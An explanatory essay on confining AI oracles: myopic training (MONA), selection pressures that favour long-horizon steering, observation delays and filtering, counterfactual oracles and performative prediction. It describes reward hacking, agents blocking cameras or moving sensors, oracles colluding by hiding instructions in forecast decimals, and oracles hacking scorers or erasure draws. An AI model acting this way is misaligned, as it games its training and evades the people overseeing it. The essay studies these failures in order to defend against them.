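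The same thing could happen in the transport office. If the engineers approve a recommendation because they expect it to help, the oracle gains by recommending things that make sense to them. If they instead wait three months and approve recommendations that were followed by a fall in measured delays, the oracle again gains from moving the sensors. Each score still applies to only one recommendation, so an auditor who checked only the length of the episode would miss the problem.

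Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide on approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help with the overseer's own plan.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task.
3. A more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the judgement.
4. The overseer completes the task in a simulator and checks the result.
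5. The agent completes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent completes the task in the real world, and the overseer passes the final reward back to the earlier steps.

The last option is ordinary reinforcement learning. Even a prediction that uses no observed results can cause trouble if the predictor understands more than the overseer. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

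In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to explore less perfect forms of approval. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an agent would behave as intended and one to predict whether it would block the camera, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The table compares his best run with the original results, which he took from data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

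| Training method | Camera-blocking trick | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is not very reassuring because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. His training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most settings only once. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the trick back. The first two rows are not an independent replication because they use the original data.

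### The price of short-sightedness

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. In the coding experiment, the agent could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge reliably and too small to do unacceptable harm. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this requirement could severely restrict systems much more capable than people.

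MONA also gives up good strategies that nobody can recognize in advance. The MONA paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. MONA can still improve on human performance. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible action, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert, because it can pick the best action at every step.

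Multi-step reward hacking can still occur without the incentive. An agent may take the first step of a harmful plan because that step scores well for some other reason, and then discover that it can finish the plan. A developer might also have given the model a "character" that pursues such plans whatever this training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues consider an accidental discovery much less dangerous than a deliberate search, but they have no theorem that rules it out. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

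### Outer loops that favour patience

A short-sighted objective also governs only the training process that uses it. Selection among learners can undo it, as in the 2020 prediction test by Krueger and colleagues. Their other simple "unit test" is a prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous action:

| | It cooperated last time | It defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| It defects now | +0.5 | −0.5 |
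| It cooperates now | 0 | −1 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, so a fully short-sighted learner should defect. But a learner that always defects earns −0.5 each time, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure because it means giving up reward now to earn more at a later step.

Learners that trained only on the current reward almost always passed. Adding selection by population-based training led many learners to cooperate, most often in large populations with frequent selection.

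Krueger and colleagues identify two mechanisms. One is that selection works over a longer period than the learner's own training. If selection happens every ten steps, a learner that has always cooperated earns 0 on the tenth step and one that has always defected earns −0.5, so the cooperator gets copied. To test this mechanism separately, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over several steps. Learners again started cooperating, but only if the total covered more than one step.

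That can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced some cooperation even when selection happened after every step. The other mechanism is a correlation between a learner's present and past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in the better column of the table. Selection then credits its present behaviour with a benefit that came from its past behaviour. A lone defector among cooperators does well for one step and may be copied, but from the next step on it earns −0.5 and risks being replaced.

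Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, can be misled by the same correlation even without an outer loop. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the learner kept an average of the rewards that had followed each action. It usually chose the action with the higher average, and otherwise picked at random. If it had cooperated and defected equally often at the previous step, the averages would be −0.5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it would correctly defect.

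In practice the learner tends to repeat its previous action. If it switches to defecting after cooperating for a while, it earns 0.5 the first time and −0.5 each time after that, so the average for defecting soon falls below the average for cooperating. It then switches back, loses 1 point once, and earns 0 for as long as it keeps cooperating. The two averages stay close together, and the learner spends most of its time cooperating.

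In three of the five runs in Krueger and colleagues' main results, the Q-learner cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. These runs make the failure look more common than it was. In the full set, 10 of 30 learners mostly cooperated, and all of them had an artificial start, with a false memory of a bad result from defecting and a first step that treated them as having just cooperated. Without this start, they always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the correlation can sustain cooperation, but not that ordinary Q-learning is likely to produce it.

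This is similar to the superrational cooperation between copies of an oracle, since in both cases a present choice is evidence about an earlier one. But a Q-learner only averages rewards and doesn't reason about copies of itself, so a designer can't rule out this kind of cooperation just by showing that a system is too simple to reason about decision theory.

The loan test with the frozen decision-maker extends the general point to language models, because information about later results again bypassed a short-sighted objective. It did so through the approval score, however, and Farquhar and colleagues did not test the effect of developers selecting among models trained with MONA. Theorem 3.1 would not cover a vendor's decision to keep only the traffic oracles whose cities had the lowest measured delays. An oracle that happened to recommend moving the sensors would be more likely to be kept.

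### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to solve the problem with context swapping. They run several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to a different copy after each step in a fixed rotation. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner. If there are more learners than steps between selections, selection happens before any learner returns to a copy it has influenced.

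With twenty traffic oracles, the vendor could move each one to a new city every week. If an oracle made Leeds easier to predict but lost some accuracy in doing so, it would be in Bristol the following week, and its successor in Leeds would get the better score. Selection would then disfavor oracles that do this.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour nearly to the level seen without population-based training. It worked less well for small populations with very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, learners in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learners from settling into cooperation.

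The researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted what each user would click on and chose the top article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning what users wanted, by changing their interests, or by driving away users who were hard to predict.

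The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 networks each. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also made the user base and the users' interests change faster. Within a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the entire audience. The extra change appeared only in networks that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Less accurate networks caused less change with population-based training than without it. Krueger and colleagues built these effects on users into the simulation, and the result held only when the mix of users could change faster than their interests. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large the effect is on a real news service.

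Context swapping made no significant difference to the rate or extent of these changes. It relies on the copies of the environment staying similar, so that a learner faces the same task after each swap. All the simulated services began with the same users, but their audiences drifted apart, and a network that had adapted to one audience could be badly suited to the next. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made learning harder. Real cities already differ, so a vendor that rotated its traffic oracles among them would face this problem from the start.

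## Delayed, sanitized and withheld observations

Operators who are unsure of an oracle's incentives can still interfere with what it observes. They can delay information, remove parts of it or add noise, each of which makes the oracle less able to steer events. The counterfactual oracle design also withholds all information about what happened after somebody read one of the oracle's answers, which is meant to remove its incentive to steer as well.

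### Old news

In the pinball example, an error in the ball's position grows fivefold with each bounce. If a controller receives each reading three bounces late, the error in that reading has grown by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 by the time it arrives. The controller can allow for its own recent nudges if it remembers them, but not for disturbances that no reading has shown yet. Suppose errors grow by a factor *a* per step, each reading is accurate to within ε, and disturbances add up to *w* per step. After a delay of *d* steps, the controller can be wrong about the present position by up to

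aᵈε + w(aᵈ − 1)/(a − 1)

For example, suppose the sensor is accurate to 0.08 mm and each bounce adds an unpredictable bump of up to 0.1 mm. With a delay of three bounces, the uncertainty is 10 + 3.1 = 13.1 mm, which is still less than the 20 mm radius of a disc. With a delay of four, it is 50 + 15.6 = 65.6 mm, and the controller can no longer track the ball. A better sensor reduces only the first term in each sum. With perfect readings, the bumps would still add up to 78 mm over five bounces.

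How much a delay matters therefore depends on how fast errors grow in the meantime. The table shows what happens to an error in the city's traffic figures before the oracle receives them.

| Change in errors per week | After a 4-week delay | After a 52-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Grow by 40% | 3.8 times as large | About 40 million times as large |
| Grow by 2% | 1.08 times as large | 2.8 times as large |
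| Stay the same | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Shrink by 10% | 0.66 times as large | 0.004 times as large |

Many harmful plans could be slow. If an oracle's advice moves 2 per cent of the remaining drivers into a single corridor each week, month-old figures are out of date by at most 8 percentage points. The oracle can predict most of that change because it recommended the change. The delay gives the engineers a four-week head start in reversing a change, but they could easily miss a slow one.

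A fixed delay also leaves the number of reports unchanged. If the weekly figures always arrive four weeks late, the oracle still receives one set every week after the first month. The delay loosens the oracle's control but keeps the feedback rate the same, whereas monthly reports would lower the rate.

Delay works better when combined with a memory wipe. Suppose traffic on the ring road rises to 100 cars an hour above its target and stays there until somebody acts. The figures arrive three weeks late, and each week the oracle recommends removing whatever excess they show. An oracle with a memory would recommend the correction once and wait for the figures to reflect it. A wiped oracle sees the same excess in the next three reports and repeats the recommendation each time, which leaves traffic 300 cars an hour below the target. It could avoid overshooting by recommending the removal of only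 a tenth of the reported excess each week, but it would then take nine weeks to halve an excess that the oracle with a memory removes in four. The wipe would no longer help if the office listed the oracle's recent recommendations in its question.

### Removing facts

Sanitizing an oracle's observations can mean removing facts about the world, such as the location of a hospital, or removing evidence of the effects of the oracle's own advice. It can also mean adding noise to the observations without removing anything.

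A filter hides a fact completely only if everything that remains is statistically independent of it. No amount of intelligence can then recover the fact. If anything that remains depends on the fact, a capable reasoner may be able to infer it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The system cannot observe the person's physical activity, but a fitness tracker's step count reveals part of it. Dirty gym clothes would reveal more, especially if the person doesn't wear the tracker in the gym, but an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone would add nothing.

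If the transport office deletes the hospital from the oracle's map, the oracle may still be able to infer that it exists from night-time traffic, the bus timetable or ambulance routes. The office has to find every such trace, because any one of them may be enough.

Removing facts can make the oracle's advice worse, and Everitt and colleagues give a test for when this can happen. An observation is useful to a system only if, given everything else the system observes, it carries information about an outcome the system's decision can affect. The estimate of walking distance fails this test, so deleting it doesn't make the advice worse. The hospital's location passes, because an oracle without it might recommend closing the access road. The test uses only a diagram of causes and effects, so it shows where accuracy could be lost but not how much.

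Designers could also let a system observe everything and delete facts afterwards. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes agents that choose the best action in an altered model of the world and then carry it out in the real one. If the model contains a readable list of physical objects, engineers could delete from the list some of the weapons that people hold. The agent would then make no plans to deal with those weapons, and people would be more likely to win a fight against it. Traces of the deleted objects matter less here, provided the planner treats the edited list as true and doesn't look for evidence against it.

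Holtman also considers editing the agent's model to include weapons that people don't have, so that the agent is less willing to start a fight, but warns that this could make some agents more dangerous. Both kinds of editing require a model that engineers can read. They also make the agent plan for a world that doesn't exist, so a careless deletion can cause the same kind of mistake as the missing hospital.

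### Hiding the results of advice

The office could try to stop the traffic oracle from learning the effects of its advice by hiding whether the engineers followed it. Suppose they follow it half the time. The ring road normally carries 1,000 cars an hour, with a standard deviation of 100 from week to week, and the oracle's plan would add 200. If the variation follows a bell curve, an oracle with a record of its recommendation can infer with 84 per cent accuracy from one week's figure whether the engineers used the plan.

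If the office added random noise with a standard deviation of 300 to the figure, the oracle's accuracy would fall to 62 per cent, not much better than guessing. But if the engineers kept the same plan for ten weeks and the office added fresh noise each time, the average of the ten figures would be as informative as one clean figure, and accuracy would return to 84 per cent. The noise makes the inference ten times slower, but it also makes honest forecasts worse, since a forecast for next week has to start from the same noisy figures. Adding the same random amount every week would not work either, because it cancels out when the oracle compares one week with another.

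The oracle needs a memory or a table of past figures to average out noise, so adding noise also works better with a memory wipe. The office could keep all effects of the oracle's advice out of the data by supplying only figures from before its first recommendation, but the oracle's information about the city would get older every week.

### Rewarding only unread answers

The counterfactual oracle gets complete feedback, but only on answers that had no readers. Suppose the office wants a forecast of Friday's average delay, which is the quantity F. With Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, a run has four steps:

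1. On Monday the oracle gives its forecast, o, which goes into sealed storage.
2. A random device decides whether an erasure event, E, occurs. The chance might be one in 20, and the oracle cannot predict the result.
3. If no erasure occurs, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do they read the forecast.
4. If an erasure occurs, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic scorer waits until Friday, takes the true delay from a source that the designers chose in advance, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The episode then ends.

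The reward is

R = I_E S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule. Sending the special output *e* therefore gains the oracle nothing, whether or not an erasure occurs.

Everitt and colleagues describe the two cases as a read mode and a reward mode. The oracle never has both the ability and the incentive to influence the world in the same mode. In read mode, its answer can influence the world, but the oracle gains nothing from that influence. In reward mode, the oracle would gain from influencing the outcome, but nobody sees its answer.

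The shutdown makes a limit on answer length unnecessary. The office can ask for forecasts for a thousand junctions at once and add up the scores. If no erasure occurs, the office can immediately start another oracle with a new question.

### Why the best answer is the honest one

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. A common example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Suppose Friday's delay is equally likely to be 10 or 20 minutes. A forecast of 15 is always off by 5 minutes and scores −25. A forecast of 12 is off by 2 minutes half the time and 8 minutes the other half, so its expected score is −(4 + 64)/2 = −34.

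The proof for the counterfactual oracle starts by splitting the expected reward into two factors:

E(R) = P(E) × E(S(F, o) | E)

Answers that people read earn nothing, so only erasures contribute. The oracle can't change the probability of an erasure, P(E), so it maximizes its reward by maximizing the second factor. For the squared error, this factor is

E(−(F − o)² | E) = −Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)²

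The variance, Var(F | E), measures how unpredictable the delay is when nobody reads the forecast. The oracle can't reduce it, because an unread forecast has no effect on the traffic. In symbols, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every possible forecast o, and the same holds for the variance. The oracle can change only the last term, which is never above zero and reaches zero when

o = E(F | E)

The best forecast is therefore the expected delay given that nobody reads it. If people did read it, the variance would also depend on the forecast, and the oracle could gain by choosing one that made the traffic more predictable.

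Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for other proper scoring rules. Take any smooth curve g that bends upwards everywhere, and let

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

where g′ is the slope of the curve. If the expected value of F is m, the expected score is the height at m of the straight line that touches the curve at o. Such a line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches it, so the expected score is highest when o = m, and it then equals g(m).

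This also works for questions with a list of possible answers. The office might ask which road is most likely to have Friday's worst jam, and how likely that is. The office scores the stated probability against 1 if the oracle named the right road and 0 if it didn't. If g also rises with o, the oracle does best by naming the most likely road. With g(o) = o², naming a road with a 50 per cent chance has an expected score of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a road with a 30 per cent chance.

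### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design in a very small 2017 experiment, in which they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the predictions, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did read them, each company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of its predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6.

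The network learned only from erasures. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions, but not on those that people read. Even if the network perfectly predicts the profit each company makes when the prediction goes unread, its prediction is too low by 30 per cent of that profit when people do read it. This gives a mean squared error of about 19 across all 26 companies, which more training doesn't reduce.

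The experiment illustrates the proof but doesn't test safety. Armstrong and O'Rourke used a formula to simulate the effect of an announcement, and the network was far too simple to plan to influence anyone.

In the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai restated the design in machine learning terms. An erasure means that the current case has become a training case. The correct answer must come from a process that the oracle's output cannot influence, and training must continue for as long as people use the oracle, so that the system can adapt when the world changes.

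The random draw has another benefit, which Dai credits to Paul Christiano. Because the draw comes after the answer, the training cases are a random sample of all cases. A learner that can't predict the draw can't tell training from use, so it can't behave well only in training. Dai adds that the oracle might still perform badly, and perhaps harmfully, while it adapts to a change.

### A forecast for a world without readers

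Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. It describes a world where nobody reads the answer, but the person asking already knows that they will read it. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Without an answer, the chance is 40 per cent. If the oracle announces 40 per cent, the founder and her investors react in ways that reduce the chance to about 31 per cent.

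Armstrong and O'Rourke don't dispute this, and their experiment shows the error. For some questions, people want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks hope the prediction will prove false because they acted on it. If the traffic oracle forecasts a two-hour jam on Friday, the office can change the signals to prevent it. An oracle whose forecast had to be right even after it was announced might instead choose one that nobody would act on.

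The objection is stronger when people need to know what will actually happen. A driver who reads that the ring road will be clear on Friday wants to know whether it will still be clear after everyone else has read the same forecast. The counterfactual oracle can answer this only if few people read the forecast or its readers hardly react. Heitzig prefers answers that remain correct after people have read them, but several answers often meet this condition, and something has to choose between them.

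A counterfactual forecast can also do harm by accident. If the oracle honestly predicts that a company will fail, investors may panic and cause the failure. This can happen even though the reward doesn't favour self-fulfilling forecasts, so the oracle has no reason to look for them.

E(F | E) describes a world in which people asked a question and received a blank screen. If erasures are so rare that the office calls an emergency meeting whenever one happens, the oracle will predict Friday's traffic as it would be after such a meeting. Users therefore have to carry on after an erasure much as they would have if they had never asked.

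### Asking again

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking another oracle after a blank screen, though this is the most natural response. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased. The users want to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the outcome if neither answer has any influence. The first oracle instead predicts E(F | E₁), and if it expects the users to ask again, its prediction includes their reaction to the second oracle's answer.

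In the company example, suppose that after every erasure, people keep asking copies of the same network until they get a prediction they can read. If every copy predicts p, a company with an unread profit of 6 now earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p even when the first copy's prediction is erased. Copies that predict 6 are trained on a profit of 7.8, which raises their prediction. The higher prediction raises the profit again, and this continues until the copies predict 10.5, which is what the company earns after people read that prediction. Repeated questions therefore bring back the self-fulfilling prophecy, even though no network has learned from a case in which people read its own prediction.

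Independent users can cause the same problem even if each follows its own rules. One commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle and make their own random draws. When one group's oracle has an erasure, people still read the other oracles' predictions. The oracles then learn from one another's effects and may end up making manipulative predictions. To prevent this, the groups would have to share a single random draw so that all their erasures happen together, but rival investment firms would have little reason to agree to that.

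Oracles might also help one another deliberately. While one oracle waits for its score, people read the answers of others. Two oracles could each include instructions that lead readers to build a system that rewards the other one. They could hide these instructions in the last decimal places of their forecasts. Changing a perfect forecast by less than 0.001 minutes adds less than 0.000001 to its squared error, and a thousand forecasts with six surplus decimal places each could hold 6,000 digits of instructions.

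Rounding the forecasts would remove most of that room. The trade also requires superrational oracles, because neither oracle gains from carrying out its own half of the bargain. A shared random draw would help here too, but only if each oracle believes no others exist outside the arrangement.

### The automatic scorer

The proof assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the scorer. In the discussion of Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine, not an ideal judge of correctness. If the oracle can hack the scorer, the designers are still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt them, which is the original problem with boxes.

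One reply was that the scorer can be extremely simple. It stores the forecast, receives the true value from an independent source, and calculates the distance between the two. This gives the oracle far less to exploit than a human reader would. Another participant pointed out that gradient descent doesn't reward an oracle for discovering such a hack, so the danger comes from the kind of system that training happens to produce.

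Training might produce an oracle that tries to minimize its actual error, or one that tries to minimize the number the scorer calculates. Training results can't distinguish the two, for the same reason that BoMAI can't rule out the memory-cell model from experience. Even the first kind of oracle might try to change the traffic to match its forecast if it found a way out of its box. The designers would need an oracle that minimizes its error while ignoring any influence it has on the outcome, which the discussion described as a rather unnatural kind of agent. In a note added to the post, Dai withdrew an earlier claim that a simple, secure scorer makes such hacking impossible.

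The random device also needs protection. Under the squared-error rule, a scored forecast receives zero or less and a forecast that people read receives exactly zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would gain by preventing erasures. Under a rule that gives only positive scores, it would gain by causing them.

The oracle can also give harmful answers without tampering with anything. Dai describes a future in which a hostile AI or government takes control of the oracle's training signal. On a smaller scale, suppose a dishonest contractor runs the road sensors and would report a false delay whenever an erasure occurs. An accurate oracle predicts the false figure, because that is what the scorer will use. It has no advance information about whether an erasure will occur, so it gives the same answer in the weeks when people read it. The contractor can therefore control the published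 forecast by falsifying only the figures for weeks with an erasure. For reasons like these, Dai considers it wrong or misleading to call the design safe without qualification.

### What erasures cost

Every erasure leaves the users without an answer, but erasing fewer answers gives the oracle fewer cases to learn from. The table assumes one question a week.

| Chance of an erasure | Answers lost per year | Time to collect 100 scored answers |
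|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 26 | About 4 years |
| 1 in 10 | About 5 | About 19 years |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 every two years | About 192 years |

The office can speed this up by asking many questions at once, since one erasure then produces a score for each of them. But the scores for a thousand junctions on the same Friday are not independent, because rain or a football match affects all the junctions.

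Some erasures do much more harm than others. If an erasure occurs when the office asks which neighbourhoods to evacuate before a flood, it has to decide without the oracle's advice. The office could reserve the oracle for less important questions, but then the random sample would contain no floods.

The scorer also needs a true value to compare with the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, so the users must be willing to pay for an experiment without seeing the oracle's prediction of its result.

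The wait can be impractical for long-range questions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) considers asking how to solve climate change so that the Earth has a healthy climate in 100 years. Waiting a century to score each answer is probably too slow for training, and following a bad answer for that long would be very harmful. The paper describes an alternative called debate, in which two systems argue for different answers and a person immediately rewards the more convincing one. But the reward then depends on a human reader, which the counterfactual oracle was designed to avoid.

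### Erasure only in the model

Holtman proposes a variant without real erasures. The oracle learns about the actual world, in which people read every answer. It then builds a second model, in which the same people always see a blank screen, and chooses the answer that would be the best prediction in that model. The real screen always shows this answer, and users don't have to wait for a scorer before asking again.

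A diagram by Everitt and colleagues contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the oracle's answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real one, where people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke approximate this separation with a random draw, while Holtman builds it directly into the planner.

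The oracle has to predict how people respond to a blank screen, but its records contain no examples of this. Holtman describes real erasures as a form of exploration that fills this gap. The oracle could instead use occasions when people asked about something else. An answer about parking at the stadium reveals nothing about the ring road, so what happened on the ring road that week could show what happens without a forecast.

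This substitute works only if the two kinds of week are otherwise alike. The office may ask about the ring road mainly when it expects trouble there, in which case the weeks when it asked about parking would have been quieter anyway. The oracle would then underestimate the delays, and scoring its predictions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the blank-screen week it was predicting never happens. A few real erasures a year would let the office check those predictions. Holtman's variant also doesn't solve the problem of second oracles, because the people in the model might respond to a blank screen by asking another oracle.

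## Predictions that change what they predict

The counterfactual oracle does not account for the effect of its own forecast. Researchers use the term performative prediction for a forecast that changes the outcome it predicts once people act on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same small country road. The road is the fastest route when the system recommends it, but not once the crowd arrives.

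### Effect, return and selection

It is easy to run together three claims about a system of this kind:

- Effect: its answer changes the world.
- Return: the change reaches the system later as an input, for example in a new question or in new training data.
- Selection: a training process, or the people who run it, favour the system because its answers had that effect.

Only selection gives the system an incentive to steer. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a case in which selection, effect and return could all occur. Some hospitals use models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies (effect). The hospital records the death and trains the next version of the model on it (return).

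Suppose 40 out of 100 similar patients would die even with full treatment. Model A gives each of the 100 a 40 per cent chance of dying. The doctors keep treating them, 40 die, and the model's average squared error is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Model B gives each of the 100 a 100 per cent chance of dying. The doctors stop treatment, all 100 die, and the model's error is zero. Retraining would change neither model, because each one's forecast matches the deaths that follow it. But a hospital that tried both models and selected the more accurate one would choose model B.

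Kehrenberg and colleagues' survey has exact terms for this difference. Let Risk(θ, D(θ′)) be the expected error of model θ on the data that arise after somebody deploys model θ′. A model θₛ is performatively stable if

θₛ = argmin Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

and a model θₒ is performatively optimal if

θₒ = argmin Risk(θ, D(θ))

where both searches run over all models θ. The search for a stable model holds the data fixed while it compares candidates. The search for an optimal model gives each candidate credit for the data it brings about. Models A and B are both stable, but only B is optimal.

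Kehrenberg and colleagues regard the optimal model as typically the more desirable target, because it has the lowest achievable error after deployment. It is the worse target for somebody trying to confine an AI, because it rewards influence that makes the world easier to predict. The survey also notes that performative prediction is a special case of the decision problems studied in reinforcement learning, where the action is deploying a model. A developer who searches for the optimal model is therefore doing reinforcement learning on the world, even if each model only makes forecasts.

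### Repeating a forecast until it comes true

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the company earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p if people read a forecast of p. If the developers publish each forecast and retrain the model on the result, profits go from 7.8 to 8.88 and then to about 9.53. Each round closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap to 10.5. Repeatedly questioning counterfactual oracles leads to the same figure. An answer such as 10.5, which is still correct after people have heard it, is called a self-consistent answer or fixed point.

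This process involves effect and return but no selection, because each model only fits the latest results and nobody rewards a model for raising profits. Profits are still 75 per cent higher than they would have been without forecasts, so a system can have a large effect on the world without any incentive to steer it.

Selection would lead somewhere else. Suppose the profit also varies at random, with a variance of 20 − p, so that an optimistic forecast makes the results steadier. The expected squared error is then

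(20 − p) + (4.2 − 0.4p)²

The self-consistent forecast of 10.5 has an error of 9.5. A forecast of 13.6 is about 1.2 too high, but its error is only about 7.9 because it calms the company so much. A developer who chose among models by their error after deployment would therefore choose one whose forecasts are too high.

Repetition doesn't always lead to a self-consistent answer. It works for the company because raising the forecast by 1 raises the profit by only 0.6. Suppose drivers react so strongly to forecasts of delays on the ring road that a forecast of p minutes produces a delay of 30 − 1.5p minutes. A forecast of 12 would be correct. But if the transport office starts with 10, the delay is 15 minutes, announcing 15 leads to 7.5, and announcing 7.5 leads to 18.75, moving further from 12 each time. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach a stable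 model only if the error function and the world's reaction are both sufficiently well-behaved.

Some questions have no self-consistent answer. Fybish and Susnjak's other medical example is a model that estimates patients' risk of returning to hospital soon after discharge, so that staff can arrange follow-up care for those at high risk. Suppose half of a group of patients return without follow-up and 10 per cent return with it, and the hospital arranges follow-up whenever the forecast is at least 30 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent then leads to a return rate of 10 per cent, and a forecast of 10 per cent leads to a rate of 50 per cent. Models trained on the previous year's results would alternate between these two forecasts, and every second year the hospital would withdraw follow-up care from people who needed it.

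The hospital could avoid this by asking how many patients would return with follow-up and how many would return without it. Neither answer depends on the forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the same remedy for a bank whose forecasts of default affect the interest rates it charges, which then affect who defaults. The bank could ask for the risk of default at each interest rate. But they point out that customers may also change their finances to lower their predicted risk, which is harder to fix because the bank doesn't control how customers react.

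### Several correct answers

Other questions have the opposite problem of too many self-consistent answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Announcing 10 per cent makes that forecast correct because investors lose heart, but announcing 90 per cent would also make itself correct. A forecast of 80 per cent is self-consistent too, but unstable. In Heitzig's formula for people's reactions, if the oracle keeps revising its forecast to match the result, a forecast of 79 per cent drifts down towards 10, while one of 81 per cent drifts up towards 90.

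An oracle that must give one number therefore has to choose, and honesty doesn't settle the choice because all three numbers are true once announced. The choice may decide whether the company survives. Accuracy is a poor guide too. A correct forecast of probability q has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for both 10 and 90 per cent and 0.16 for 80 per cent. Selecting oracles by their accuracy would eliminate those that answer 80 per cent, but it wouldn't favour either of the other two answers, even though the startup almost certainly fails under one and almost certainly succeeds under the other.

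Heitzig accepts that an oracle will influence people, since they ask for forecasts in order to act on them. He worries that a capable oracle could come to use its freedom to choose among predictions to bring about outcomes it favours, such as a predictable world.

One way to choose would be to start with what would happen without a forecast and revise the number until it stops changing. For the founder, the forecast starts at 40 per cent, falls to 31, then to about 23, 17 and 14, and approaches 10. This rule is easy to state in advance, but it leaves the startup with a chance of success near 10 per cent only because 40 happens to be below 80.

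### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values, which a fixed rule determines completely. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it announces nothing. The set must satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any part of the answer that a reader might decide to believe, including none of it. The condition implies that whichever part readers act on, the resulting probability lies within the answer. It also implies that readers could bring about each value in the answer by acting on some part of it.

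Several sets may satisfy this condition, so the oracle reports the smallest. A standard theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest set exists. To find it, a program starts with the empty set and adds f(∅), which is 40 per cent for the founder. It then adds the probability that would follow from announcing 40 per cent, and keeps adding those that would follow from announcing any combination of the values already in the set. Under mild conditions this process approaches the smallest set without the oracle making any choices.

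The method also works for the hospital's question, which no single number could answer correctly. With no forecast, 50 per cent of patients return. If the oracle announces 50 per cent, only 10 per cent return, and if it announces 10 per cent, 50 per cent return. The oracle therefore announces the set of 10 and 50 per cent, one of which comes true whatever the hospital does about follow-up.

A set of probabilities is less precise than a single number. The founder's smallest set covers everything from 10 to about 26 per cent, plus some separate values up to 40. The program starts at 40 and never gets past the tipping point at 80, so the set leaves out 80 and 90 per cent, which would both have been correct. Heitzig's more even-handed version starts with 40 per cent and all the self-consistent numbers, and produces the range from 10 to 90 per cent. That range includes every possibility but is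 too wide to be much use to the founder. In his formula, announcing this range leaves her with a chance of about 41 per cent, about the same as if she hadn't asked.

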